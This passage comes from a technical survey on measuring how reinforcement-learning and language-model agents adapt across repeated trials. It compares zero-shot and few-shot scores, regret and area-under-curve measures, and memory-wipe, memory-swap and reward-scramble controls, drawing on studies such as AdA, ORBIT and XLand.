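- few-shot score: $S(k,k)$, with $k>1$
- first-trial score: $S(k,1)$, with $k>1$
- adaptation gain: $S(k,k)-S(1,1)$

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* tests AdA in separate episodes of 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 trials and scores only the last trial of each episode. An agent given the number of trials in advance should use the early ones to gather information and the last one to earn as much reward as it can. The last trial's score therefore reflects how well the agent balanced the two, whereas an average over all the trials would penalise it for exploring.

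This protocol needs more trials than a single long episode. Six separate episodes take 1 + 2 + 3 + 5 + 8 + 13 = 32 trials per task, while a single episode of 13 trials would provide a score for every trial number. With 1,000 tasks, each repetition of the six-episode test takes 32,000 trials.

AdA trained with budgets of up to six trials, so budgets of 8 and 13 test whether its way of learning extends to longer episodes. If performance plateaus at these budgets, the agent may have reached the best possible performance, or it may be unable to use more trials than it had in training. Comparing it with an agent trained on longer episodes would help distinguish the two.

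An agent can also show a high adaptation gain because its zero-shot score is low. Training on long episodes might teach it to explore even when it has only one trial, which would lower that score and inflate the gain. To check for this, Bauer and colleagues compared AdA with a baseline agent trained only on one-trial episodes. AdA's zero-shot scores matched the baseline's, so training with several trial budgets had not harmed its single-trial performance. With more trials, AdA improved on over 80% of the test tasks, and the matching zero-shot scores make it much more likely that these gains are real.

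#### Testing people in the same way

People cannot clear their memory between episodes, so someone who has played a task once can no longer provide a zero-shot score on it. Bauer and colleagues therefore gave each of their 100 human players a single budget of 1, 2, 3, 5 or 8 trials for each task. The mix of budgets across the 30 single-player tasks and the order of the tasks differed from player to player, and similar tasks were never close together. Before each trial, players saw how many trials remained, information that AdA also received.

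After a few technical failures, each combination of task and budget had an average of 19.3 episodes. This is enough to estimate a median across tasks but rather few for individual tasks. Suppose that players succeed one time in three with one trial and two times in three with two trials. With 19 episodes at each budget, the measured difference has a standard error of about 0.15, so the true gain of 0.33 is only about twice the error. The same calculation applies to an agent whose success depends partly on luck, but its tester can run more episodes.

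#### Ranking agents on both abilities

Bauer and colleagues ranked one agent above another only if its median score was at least as high at every budget *k* and higher at one or more. An agent that scored 0.5 at *k* = 1 and 0.7 at *k* = 5 would tie with one that scored 0.4 and 0.9, because the first has the better zero-shot score and the second has the better few-shot score. This rule prevents a large improvement in one ability from hiding a loss in the other, but it leaves many pairs of agents tied.

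### Why the first-trial score is not the zero-shot score

The first trial of a long episode can understate zero-shot performance, so using it as the zero-shot test saves trials but can overstate the agent's gain. In the example of the lever and the two boxes, an ideal agent scores 0.6 if it has a single trial but only 0.5 in the first of two. Using the first-trial score in place of the zero-shot score therefore raises its measured gain from 0.4 to 0.5.

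The difference between the two measurements is the reward that the agent gives up in the first trial in order to explore:

$$\underbrace{S(k,k)-S(k,1)}_{\text{rise within the episode}}=\underbrace{S(k,k)-S(1,1)}_{\text{adaptation gain}}+\underbrace{S(1,1)-S(k,1)}_{\text{cost of exploring}}$$

In the example, this is 0.5 = 0.4 + 0.1. The last term cannot be negative for an agent that is optimal at every budget, because the strategy it uses when given only one trial earns as much in that trial as any strategy could. The term can be negative for a real agent, for instance one that handles one-trial episodes badly because they were rare in its training.

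The reward lost to exploring is usually of interest in its own right, but it distorts comparisons between agents. Suppose two agents have identical zero-shot and few-shot scores, but one gives up reward to explore in its first trial, while the other explores only when it loses no reward by doing so. The first agent's score will rise more steeply within the episode. That agent will also appear to generalise less well, even though both would do equally well if given only a single trial.

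A recent result with language models may be an example of this. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* introduces ORBIT, a method that trains language models on three-trial episodes of simple games. On two games not used in training, larger models did better, especially in the third trial. First-trial success rose only slightly with size and could even fall for the largest model, which has 14 billion parameters. The researchers suggest that this model may spend the first trial gathering information, so a lower first-trial score, taken as a zero-shot score, would not necessarily mean that it generalises worse.

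The experiment cannot settle whether exploration caused the drop in first-trial success, because it reports the version of each model with the best success rate in the third trial. That choice might favour versions that do worse in the first. A direct test would be to tell the same model that it has only one attempt. If its success rate recovered, exploration would be the likely reason for the drop. However, ORBIT's training uses no one-trial episodes, so the new instruction would be unfamiliar and could affect the result. When a proper zero-shot test is impractical, it is better to label the score "first-trial" than "zero-shot".

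### When the agent does not know its budget

If none of the agent's inputs depend on the trial budget, the agent cannot behave differently in the first trial of a long episode than in a one-trial episode, so its first-trial score equals its zero-shot score, apart from chance. For the same reason, its score in trial 5 of a 13-trial episode equals its last-trial score with a budget of five. A single long episode provides all the scores, so the test needs 13 trials per task instead of 32.

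An agent can receive information about whether more trials will follow in several ways. AdA has inputs for the trials and time remaining, and ORBIT's instructions mention that the model will attempt the same task several times. For a valid zero-shot test, all such inputs have to indicate that there will be no second trial. Otherwise, the agent will explore to prepare for trials that don't happen.

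Withholding the budget from the agent reduces the compute the test needs, but it also changes what the agent should do. In the example of the lever and the boxes, if a second trial follows with probability *p*, its reward is in effect discounted by *p*, so the agent should open a box whenever *p* is above 0.25. An agent trained on an even mixture of one-trial and two-trial episodes should therefore open a box every time, and its zero-shot score will be 0.5. An equally capable agent that is told its budget will score 0.6.

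The zero-shot score of an uninformed agent depends on the lengths of its training episodes. If they were mostly long, the agent will tend to explore in a one-trial test, and its score will understate what it could do if it knew it had only one attempt. That may still be the right score to report if the agent won't know how many attempts it has in use either. Comparisons should be between agents that are all informed or all uninformed.

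### What totals hide

Many tests report only an agent's total score for an episode, which hides whether it improved from trial to trial. Suppose one agent scores 0.6 in each of five trials, and another scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Both total 3.0, but the first doesn't improve, while the second more than quadruples its score. A third agent could get steadily worse, scoring 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and have the same total.

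Total return over a long episode is particularly insensitive to zero-shot ability. In XLand-MiniGrid, the main measure is the return over 25 trials. If the best score in each trial is 1, an agent that is perfect from the start totals 25, and one that fails completely in the first trial and is perfect afterwards totals 24, which is only 4% less. Agents with very different zero-shot performance can also get the same total. An agent that scores 0.8 in every trial totals 20, as does one that scores 0 in the first five trials and 1 in the other 20.

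This is less of a problem in XLand-MiniGrid than elsewhere, because an agent that sees neither the goal nor the rules can hardly do well over 25 trials without learning. The total is a reasonable measure of overall performance there, but researchers cannot split it into zero-shot and few-shot parts afterwards.

Training in XLand-MiniGrid also differs from AdA's in that each task has a fixed number of steps rather than a fixed number of trials, so an agent that solves a task faster gets more attempts at it. With the settings Nikulin and colleagues list, a task lasts 12,800 steps. Trials on their 13 × 13 grid are limited to 507 steps by default, so even an agent that never succeeds gets about 25 trials, and a successful one gets many more.

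#### Curves over hundreds of trials

A curve with one point per trial avoids the problem of totals, if the early points are easy to read. In the XLand-100B experiments, Nikulin and colleagues let agents trained by Algorithm Distillation attempt each of 1,024 unseen tasks 500 times. On the simpler of their two datasets, the average return rose from about 0.28 to 0.4. These agents do not know how long the run will be, so the first point of the curve can serve as a zero-shot score. The improvement is evidence that they learn, but it is small for so many attempts. On an axis of 500 trials, the first five fill only 1% of the width, so a reader can barely see the range in which AdA does most of its learning.

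Tarasov and colleagues use the normalised area under the curve, which is the area under the agent's performance curve over 100 trials divided by the corresponding area for an expert policy. They prefer it because it takes the whole run into account and is less noisy than the score in any one trial. However, because the area is essentially a total, an agent that scores 0.6 in each of five trials could get nearly the same value as one that goes from 0.2 to 0.9 over five trials.

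They also report performance after 25, 50 and 100 trials, and find that it stays stable. These checkpoints come too late to judge adaptation, since an optimal agent would need at most four trials in these grid worlds. A flat curve from trial 25 onwards could mean that the agent had already fully adapted or that it never adapted. Their tests in simulated robot environments are more informative because they last four trials, with checkpoints after 1, 2 and 4.

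#### Regret

Regret is the reward that an agent misses compared with a perfect player who knows the task from the start. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* defines it over several attempts at the same task, which in the terms used here gives

$$\mathrm{Reg}_k(M)=k\,J^{*}(M)-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{k}G_i\right],$$

where $G_i$ is the reward in trial $i$ and $J^{*}(M)$ is the highest average reward per trial that any policy can achieve on task $M$.

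For a fixed number of trials, regret contains the same information as the total. The agents with a total of 3.0 over five trials all have a regret of 2 if the best score per trial is 1. But when regret is plotted against *k*, a curve that flattens indicates that the agent has learned the task. With the lever and the boxes, $J^{*}$ is 1. An agent that always pulls the lever loses 0.4 in every trial, so its regret after six trials is 2.4. An agent that opens a box first loses 0.5 on average in the first trial and nothing after that, so its average regret stays at 0.5 however long the episode lasts.

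Even a perfect learner has some regret, because it starts without the information that the perfect player has. Regret above zero therefore does not by itself mean that the strategy is poor.

| Measure | Used for | Does it separate zero-shot from few-shot performance? |
|---|---|---|
| Last-trial score at several budgets | AdA | Yes. The score at *k* = 1 is the zero-shot score. |
| Success rate in each trial of one episode | ORBIT | Partly. It shows improvement, but starts from the first-trial score. |
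| Return over 25 trials | XLand-MiniGrid | No. |
| Average return over 500 trials, as a curve | XLand-100B | Yes in principle, if the agent does not know the budget and the early points are legible. |
| Normalised area under the curve | Tarasov and colleagues | No. Scores for the first few trials are needed as well. |
| Regret | Defined for ORBIT | Not as a single number. Its growth from trial to trial shows adaptation. |

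The simplest remedy for any of these measures is to publish the score for every trial number. Readers can then calculate the totals themselves.

### The ceiling problem

An agent that already does well on its first attempt has little room to improve. If one agent's score rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and another's from 0.9 to 0.95, the first has the larger adaptation gain (0.4 against 0.05), although the second is better at every budget. Ranking agents by gain would therefore penalise good zero-shot generalisation.

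An alternative is to ask what fraction of the remaining gap the agent closes:

$$c=\frac{S(k,k)-S(1,1)}{1-S(1,1)}$$

The two agents are equal by this measure because each closes half of its gap, though the gap is 0.8 for the first and 0.1 for the second.

Bauer and colleagues use a similar scale when they plot AdA's scores against the size of its network and memory. Their vertical axis shows $-\log(1-y)$, where $y$ is the score. Halving a score's distance from 1 always adds the same amount on this axis, so the step from 0.9 to 0.95 looks as large as the step from 0.2 to 0.6.

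From the steeper lines for higher budgets on these plots, Bauer and colleagues conclude that larger networks improve adaptation more than zero-shot generalisation. That conclusion depends on the logarithmic axis, where a line near the top can be steeper even when the score rises by less. Suppose that a larger network raised the zero-shot score from 0.5 to 0.6 and the few-shot score from 0.8 to 0.88. The adaptation gain would shrink from 0.3 to 0.28, but the few-shot line would climb more than twice as far as the zero-shot line (0.51 compared with 0.22). The steeper lines show that larger networks remove a greater share of the remaining shortfall at high budgets, but they do not by themselves show that the adaptation gain increases.

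The fraction of the gap closed is also correct only if 1 is the true maximum score. AdA's scores can exceed 1 because the best achievable reward is only an estimate. If the true maximum were 1.1, the agent that went from 0.2 to 0.6 would have closed 44% of its gap, and the one that went from 0.9 to 0.95 only 25%. Random variation also matters more near the maximum. An error of 0.02 is negligible for the first agent but is a fifth of the second agent's initial gap to 1.

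An adaptation gain needs to be read together with the two scores it comes from, because a gain of zero can mean either that an agent solved the task at once or that it never solved it. Kirk and colleagues give similar advice about the generalisation gap, the difference between performance in training and in testing. An agent that acts at random does equally badly in both, so its gap is zero, which would normally count as perfect generalisation. They recommend reporting the gap in addition to test performance.

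A test of adaptation needs enough tasks with hidden information that takes more than one trial to discover, because a task that the agent solves perfectly in one trial cannot show adaptation. Ideally, the designer would choose these tasks by calculating what a perfect agent could achieve at each budget, as is possible for 3 Spheres Jumbled. Selecting tasks because the tested agent scored badly in one trial is risky, since some of those low scores will be bad luck and will rise in the next test even without learning.

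### Learning within a single trial

The zero-shot score includes whatever the agent learns during its single trial. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) shows how much this can matter by turning image classification into a game. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and has to name its category. It loses one point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing at the same picture until it is right.

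An agent trained on this game with DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, could learn the right answer to each training picture, so it never needed a second guess. On new pictures it was sometimes wrong, and then it repeated the same wrong answer at every step. Two simple changes improved its results on new pictures. One version guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other tried the categories from most to least likely. All three versions did equally well on the training pictures.

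The effect on the score can be large. Suppose there are ten categories, a trial ends after 20 guesses, and two agents each guess right first time on 70% of new pictures. An agent that repeats its mistakes loses 20 points on each picture it first gets wrong, or 6 points per picture on average. An agent that works by elimination makes at most nine wrong guesses, so it loses at most 2.7 points per picture on average. Both agents recognise new pictures equally well, so the difference in their zero-shot scores comes entirely from what they do after a mistake.

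#### Uncertainty as hidden information

Ghosh and colleagues explain the result with what they call an epistemic POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process). The agent has seen only a limited number of examples, and several rules for naming pictures are consistent with them. The correct rule is therefore a hidden part of the task for the agent, even though the picture fully determines the right answer.

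Formally, let $\mathcal{D}$ be the agent's training experience and $P(M\mid\mathcal{D})$ the probability, given that experience, that the test environment is $M$. Each test trial draws one environment from this distribution and keeps it fixed until the end. The quantity to maximise is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim P(M\mid\mathcal{D})}\left[J_M(\pi)\right],$$

where $J_M(\pi)$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $M$. If the prior beliefs behind this distribution are correct, $J(\pi)$ is exactly the expected reward in the test. The policy that maximises it is the Bayes-optimal policy for a single trial. It will often use what happens early in the trial to decide what to do later, even when the agent can see everything.

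Another of their examples is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can read a map, which always worked in the zoos where it trained. It can also look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. Ordinary training favours the map, but if the robot misreads more than 5% of new maps, looking through the windows is the better strategy in a new zoo. So an agent can have a low zero-shot score because it relies too heavily on what it learned in training and fails to gather information it could easily get.

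Because only one trial counts, the best policy explores less thoroughly than it would with more trials. Ghosh and colleagues point out that strategies such as Thompson sampling, which accept early losses to perform well later, are less suitable here.

#### Where zero-shot ends and few-shot begins

Under Kirk and colleagues' definition, zero-shot evaluation rules out extra training on the test tasks and any data collected from them beforehand. The policy may still adapt during a trial by using that trial's history. In *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Biedenkapp likewise describes agents that infer the hidden properties of an environment from recent observations and keep updating their estimate as they act.

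An agent that adapts quickly enough may therefore show no adaptation gain. *METTA*, for example, reports strong returns from the first trial, with little change in later trials, in a task where the agent has to find out a target velocity. A flat curve at a high level is compatible with very fast learning, so the curve alone can't show that the agent's memory is useless.

The length of a trial determines how much learning the zero-shot score includes. One of AdA's longest trials provides as much experience as four of its shortest, so learning that counts as zero-shot performance in a task with long trials would count as few-shot adaptation in a task with short ones. With short trials, the task also resets between attempts. A reset is essential in a task with dead ends, such as Wrong Pair Disappears, because the agent cannot recover from a mistake within the trial, but it may make little difference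 where mistakes are harmless.

Test designers can limit learning within a trial by keeping trials short. In XLand-MiniGrid, the default step limit is three times the number of cells in the grid. Nikulin and colleagues chose it so that an agent without memory could not try every possibility in each trial. If the limit is too tight, however, the agent may run out of time even when it knows the solution.

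One can also estimate how much an agent learns within its first trial by running the same tasks with only one trial each, first with the rules visible and then with the rules hidden. If the agent can use the visible rules, the difference between the two scores indicates how much the missing information hurts its performance. A small difference on tasks that cannot be solved by guessing then suggests that the agent finds out what it needs during the trial. A rising reward during the trial is weaker evidence of learning, because an agent that already knows the solution still needs time to reach the objects.

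## How to check that memory causes the improvement

An agent's score can rise from trial to trial even if the agent has learned nothing about the task. To find out whether memory causes the improvement, a tester has to change the contents of the memory, keep everything else the same and see whether the score changes.

### How scores can rise without learning

Luck is the simplest alternative explanation. An agent that succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt solves a task at least once in *k* attempts with probability

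$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

An agent that succeeds with probability *p* = 0.2 on each attempt has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, although it is no better at its tenth attempt than at its first. Any measure that keeps the best result so far can rise in this way without the agent improving. *Reward Is Enough* (2025), which presents language models as reinforcement learners that need no training on the task, plots its control experiments as a running maximum, which can never fall.

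The last-trial score avoids the problem because its expected value stays at *p*, but it is noisy. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, the standard deviation of AdA's score on a task was as high as 0.43 for a single run, and averaging over 50 runs reduced it to at most 0.06. Another good way to test whether luck explains the improvement is to give an agent without memory the same number of attempts and keep its best one. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) includes this control for a language-model agent that stores corrections from earlier tasks. The control used at least 8.2 million tokens, compared with at most 4.8 million for the agent with memory, and still scored lower on average.

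A fixed search routine is harder to rule out. In 3 Spheres Jumbled, an agent could go to the first sphere in trial 1, the second in trial 2 and the third in trial 3, whatever happens. Both this agent and a perfect learner are certain to solve the task within three trials. In the third trial, the learner always succeeds, while the routine succeeds one time in three. But if the third sphere is the right one in most of the test tasks, the routine will succeed more often in that trial.

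The trial counter can also make an agent's score rise between trials without any memory. Suppose an agent has two trials with the lever and the two boxes, and forgets everything in between. In trial 1, the counter shows that another trial is coming, so the agent opens a box and earns 0.5 on average. In trial 2, the counter shows that this is the last trial, so the agent pulls the lever and earns 0.6, which is 0.1 more than in trial 1.

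Finally, a memory may help regardless of what it contains. For example, a language model may write better answers just because its prompt includes a block of text in the expected format.

The table shows how three changes to the memory would affect a perfect learner in the second and last trial of 3 Spheres Jumbled, assuming it treats its memory as accurate.

| Change before trial 2 | Chance of success | What the control can exclude |
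|---|---|---|
| None | 2/3 | |
| Erase the memory | 1/3 | The trial counter as the cause |
| Insert the memory of a task in which a different sphere is right | 1/6 | A fixed routine, or a benefit from any memory at all |
| Reverse the recorded outcome of trial 1 | 0 | Use of the earlier attempt without regard to its result |

### Wiping the memory

The tester erases the memory at the reset before the scored trial and leaves the counter and all other inputs as they would have been. The score should fall to about the zero-shot score if the agent learns from earlier trials, but stay the same if the counter causes the improvement.

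Testing AdA zero-shot, in a one-trial episode, is equivalent to erasing its memory before the last trial of a longer episode. AdA's timing inputs count down to the end of the episode, so they are the same in both cases. They therefore cannot explain why AdA scores higher in the last trial than zero-shot, though they could explain part of a rise from the first trial to the last. An agent whose prompt includes "attempt 3" needs a separate test in which its memory is erased, because its inputs differ from those in a one-trial episode.

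Some researchers train a second agent without memory. In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019), this agent received the same inputs at each step as the main agent. It learned to avoid one option that its inputs marked as bad, but otherwise chose more or less at random. Its average reward was 0.08. A milder control is to shorten the memory. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) reports that a shorter context window sharply reduced a Transformer agent's total reward on a bandit with three levers.

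A wipe can mislead if it puts the agent in a situation that never occurred in training, such as an empty memory late in an episode. The agent may then fail because it is confused, and not because it lacks the information. Alver and Precup (2021), in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, got around this by making the wipe part of the training. Their agent lost its memory after every trial, but from the second trial on its inputs stated which task it was in. They compared it with an ordinary RL² agent on two problems:

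- In a bandit with two levers, only one of which paid, both agents guessed in the first of ten trials and then always chose correctly. Both averaged a total reward of 9.5.
- In a corridor with a goal at one end, both agents searched in the first trial and went straight to the goal in the second.

Knowing the task thus fully made up for the lost memory, which suggests that the RL² agent had used its memory to record which task it was in. Each problem had only two possible tasks, and the agents had trained on both, so the result may not apply to environments like XLand, where an agent must also remember routes and partial solutions.

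An average effect can also hide a mixture of useful and harmful memories. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, studied language-model agents that write down lessons after each task. The agents succeeded 55.5% of the time with all the lessons in the prompt and 54.1% with none, so wiping the whole memory would suggest that it was almost useless. The researchers then included lessons at random and measured how success changed with each one. Selecting lessons by this measure raised success to 66.9%.

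### Inserting the memory of a different task

If wiping an agent's memory lowers its performance, the agent needs a memory, but it may not need those particular contents. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several systems, including ReasoningBank, which gives a language model short written lessons from past tasks. Removing the lessons lowered success on all four groups of web tasks, but replacing them with irrelevant text or meaningless symbols made hardly any difference and sometimes raised success slightly. A tester who had only removed the lessons would have concluded that they taught the model something. Other systems in the study supplied full records of earlier successes, and replacing those with irrelevant material usually did reduce performance.

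In a memory swap, the tester runs the agent on one task, copies its memory at the end of a trial and inserts it into an episode on another task. A learner should do worse than with its own memory and make the mistakes that the inserted memory would lead to. An agent that follows a fixed routine should behave as before. The two tasks should look identical and differ only in what is hidden, because otherwise the agent may detect the mismatch and ignore the inserted memory.

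Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, ran both controls on a language model they had trained to keep notes in files during long tasks, such as repairing software or making a series of purchases. When earlier text dropped out of the model's context, they either blanked the notes or replaced them with notes from another task. Blank notes cut average success by 14.1 percentage points and wrong notes by 11.5, so the model clearly used what it had written. Wrong notes should have done more damage than blank ones if the model trusted them, but they did less, so it may have recognised that they did not fit. The test took place within a single long task, so it measures the use of memory within a trial, not improvement between trials.

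#### Changing the context of a world model

Yan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling to Adapt*, report a more complete set of swaps. They trained a world model, a network that predicts what the next image will look like after a given action. Its context consists of up to 256 records, each with an image, an action and the image that followed. In their MechanismGrid environment, hidden rules change how commands such as "up" or "left" move a figure on a grid with obstacles. The model trained on single rules, and the researchers then tested it with fixed weights on pairs of rules that it had never met together. A planner used the model's predictions to steer the figure to a goal. The model, the test questions and the navigation tasks stayed the same throughout, and only the context changed:

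| Context | Correct predictions | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8% | 7.7% |
| Same rules, same layout | 69.1% | 42.3% |
| Same rules, different layout | 69.1% | 40.8% |
| Wrong rule, same layout | 22.0% | 2.4% |
| Actions reassigned among the records | 40.2% | 7.4% |
| Outcomes reassigned among the records | 29.2% | 6.5% |
| One record repeated | 36.8% | 8.2% |
| Records in reverse order | 69.1% | 42.3% |

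Context with the wrong rule made the predictions worse than no context, as expected if the model relies on the content. A different layout did not harm the predictions, so the model was not just recognising the scene. Repeating one record 256 times helped little, so having a full context is not the main cause of the improvement. Reversing the order of the records is a less informative test, because the model's design gives it no information about their order.

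These results are good evidence that a network with fixed weights can infer hidden rules from experience and that a planner can act on what the network infers. But random actions produced the records before each test, so the model did not gather its own experience. The context contained no rewards, and the model had no series of trials in which to improve. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about exploration or learning from reward. Its controls, however, would work just as well on an agent like AdA.

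#### AdA's demonstrations

Bauer and colleagues inserted a teacher's demonstrations into AdA's memory in trial 1. AdA had never trained with such demonstrations, but they raised its score on the median hand-written task at every trial budget tested. Its score still remained below the teacher's.

The results on individual tasks are stronger evidence than the median. In one of the four identical-looking Same Signature tasks, the player has to bring together two objects of matching colour. Without a demonstration, AdA tried different objects. After a demonstration, it triggered the correct rule immediately and got a perfect score. A counter or a fixed routine could not have identified the correct rule, and luck is a very unlikely explanation because Bauer and colleagues saw the same pattern in other tasks with one or two rules to trigger.

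Demonstrations helped AdA less when there was more to remember, which is roughly what we would expect from an agent that depends on its memory. With three or more rules, AdA tended to remember only some of them and went back to exploring. In long navigation tasks, it did no better with a demonstration than without one, probably because the demonstration did not fit in its memory.

Human experts also demonstrated six tasks to AdA. AdA then outperformed the expert in two short navigation tasks, so it was not merely replaying the expert's actions. A demonstration did not help in Spacer Tool, a tool-use task. Memory can supply missing information about a task, but apparently not a skill the agent never learned in training.

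The experiment shows that AdA can use what is in its memory, but not quite that its usual improvement comes from there, because a teacher's successful trial is more useful than most of AdA's own first trials. A companion test could give AdA a demonstration from the wrong Same Signature task. If AdA then triggered the wrong rule, this would show that its behaviour follows the content of its memory even when that hurts performance.

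### Scrambling or removing the rewards

An agent might use its memory of earlier attempts but ignore the rewards they earned. A tester can check this by reversing, randomising or deleting the rewards in memory while leaving the rest of the record unchanged. An agent that learns from reward should improve less with random or missing rewards, and reversed rewards should lead it towards its worst attempts. If the scores do not change, the agent benefits from the attempts themselves rather than their rewards.

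Hiding the reward from the agent works as a control only if the agent has no other sign of success. In XLand, an agent can see the goal object appear, so the tester would have to hide that as well. The bandit experiment of Wang and colleagues avoided this problem because the reward was the only sign of success.

#### Do language models learn from rewards or copy their attempts?

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* on language models with no special training for it. The model attempts the same problem repeatedly, and its prompt contains earlier attempts with their rewards. They used three sets of tasks. Two, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, ask for a short program, and the reward is the share of automatic tests it passes. The third, ScienceWorld, is a text game based on school science. They took 40 tasks from each set and ran 50 trials on the programming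 problems and 10 in the game, using Qwen-3.5-9B.

The model did clearly better with true rewards than when it retried without any record, so luck does not explain the improvement. But it improved almost as much when the rewards were random or missing. Even with reversed rewards, it did much better than without a record, and only slightly worse than with true rewards on the programming problems. None of the differences between true rewards and random or missing ones was statistically significant. On MBPP+, the model scored 0.028 higher with true rewards than with random ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.042 to 0.098, so a modest benefit from the rewards is still possible.

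In a second experiment, six models received the same five attempts under every condition. Of the 360 combinations of model and task, 213 showed no improvement over trying without a record. In 133, the model improved but did at least as well with random or reversed rewards as with true ones. In the remaining 14, true rewards gave the best result. This classification exaggerates the evidence against learning from reward, because the group of 133 includes ties, even where the model could not have scored any higher. If rewards had no effect and scores never tied, true rewards would give the best result by chance in about a third of the 147 improved cases, or 49. The much lower count of 14 suggests that many scores were tied.

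Kwon and colleagues tested whether the model was copying by generating 500 programs per condition and counting how many matched one of ten earlier attempts. When the model had no record of those attempts, 16.3% matched. Showing the attempts without rewards raised this to 34.3%. Marking every attempt as a failure lowered this only to about 27%, and telling the model not to repeat its failures left it at about 30%.

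The rewards did have some effect on which attempts the model copied:

| What the model saw | Copies of the worst attempt | Copies of the best attempt |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Attempts without rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Attempts with true rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% |

Kwon and colleagues conclude that the effect of a reward is only about 14% of the effect of showing the attempt. That figure compares changes in probability on a logarithmic scale and uses the worst attempt as its reference. Showing the best attempt increased copying by 0.7 percentage points, and adding its true reward increased copying by a further 1.2 points. The model was evidently better at repeating a success than at avoiding a failure.

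Another check is to swap the contents of memory. On MBPP+, replacing the model's own attempts with attempts at a different problem halved the average score, from 0.245 to 0.122, while shuffling the lines of its own programs made almost no difference (0.243). The score therefore depended on having attempts at the right problem in memory, but those programs did not have to work. In ScienceWorld, however, attempts at a different task did about as well as the model's own (−43.0 and −42.2), so the swap provides no evidence there that the model used task-specific information.

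The study gives good evidence that copying explains most of the improvement in this setting, but language models may still be able to learn from rewards. When the researchers described rewards in words such as "failure" and "partial success", reversing them did lower the scores in ScienceWorld. They tested small and mid-range models, none of which had been trained to improve over several trials. The result is therefore weak evidence about AdA or ORBIT, whose training encourages them to use the reward.

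#### A case in which the rewards matter

*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite result. The models had to sort customers' questions and other short texts into as many as 150 categories, and after each answer they received a reward that showed only whether it was right. On one set of banking questions, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 6.2% to 72.2%. When the rewards were removed or reversed, the models hardly improved on their zero-shot performance.

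The difference probably comes from what the model already knows. A capable model can often judge a program by reading it, so it learns little from the reward. But it cannot guess which category names a bank uses, so the reward is its only evidence. If the model can judge its own answers, a reward-scramble test may show no effect even when the model can learn from rewards. The test should therefore use tasks that the agent cannot solve or judge without rewards.

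There is some copying in this result too. The best method kept only correct answers in the prompt, so the surrounding program had already discarded the mistakes. When wrong answers stayed in the prompt, the simplest method failed to learn, and a method that showed the model a random selection of past answers learned less well. Monea and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to learn from mistakes, which agrees with the finding that a low reward barely discourages copying.

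### Comparing with a single-trial baseline

The controls on memory show what a trained agent uses, but not whether it learned to do so from training over several trials. To test this, the tester trains a second agent with the same network and the same amount of experience, but only on one-trial episodes, and then gives both agents several trials with their memories intact. If training across trials matters, the two should have similar zero-shot scores, but the agent trained across trials should improve more. If they improve equally, any agent with a memory would have improved as much.

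AdA's single-trial baseline covers only the first half of this comparison, because Bauer and colleagues report its zero-shot performance and not how it does in later trials. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) covers the second half. It compares LaMer, a language-model agent trained over several attempts, with an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. The ordinary agent took the test once without memory and once with its earlier attempts and written reflections on them. The scores are the percentage of tasks solved at least once in three attempts:

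| Agent | Sokoban | Minesweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no memory | 44.1 | 55.1 | 75.2 |
| Ordinary training, with memory | 47.9 | 60.4 | 74.0 |
| LaMer | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

The middle row is needed to show how much of LaMer's advantage comes from memory alone, which is about a third in Sokoban, a quarter in Minesweeper and none in Webshop. The rest could come from learning between attempts, from better play within each attempt, or from trying more varied solutions, which helps because the measure counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds.

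### Controls that are usually missing

Baselines without memory and baselines with single-trial training are fairly common. Swaps between matched tasks and scrambled rewards are much rarer for agents trained to improve from trial to trial, whose improvement most needs explaining. Yan and colleagues tested a world model, Luo and colleagues tested memory within one long task, and both Kwon and colleagues and Monea and colleagues tested models that were not trained to improve across trials. The published results for AdA are good evidence against the luck and counter explanations, and the demonstrations make a fixed routine implausible. However, the results don't include a direct measurement of how much AdA's improvement depends on the content of its own earlier trials.

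The missing tests would take little compute compared with training, because they don't change the weights. For AdA, a tester could save the memory after the first trial of one Same Signature task, load it before the second trial of another, and compare the score with those for an intact and an empty memory. It would help to report the agent's actions as well as its score. A lower score could mean only that the foreign memory confused the agent, but an attempt to apply the first task's rule would be strong evidence that the agent had learned that rule from the memory.

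## How to put scores from different tasks on one scale

The same raw reward can be excellent in one XLand task and poor in another, because the agent earns reward on every frame in which the goal holds. In Don't Act, one of AdA's hand-written tasks, the goal holds from the start, and a player who leaves the two objects alone earns reward for the whole trial. In Crafting Pyramid, the player first has to use a chain of seven production rules to merge eight objects into four, then two, then one, and earns reward only in the time that remains. Trials also differ in length, and a 40-second trial has four times as many frames for earning reward as a 10-second one.

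Stooke and colleagues point out that the best achievable rewards can differ by orders of magnitude between tasks, so an average of raw rewards mostly reflects the tasks with large rewards. Suppose the maximum is 200 in one task and 10 in another. An agent that goes from 100 to 110 in the first task and from 10 to 0 in the second keeps the same average, although it now fails the second task completely.

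The usual remedy is to divide the reward by a normaliser, an estimate of the best achievable reward on that task:

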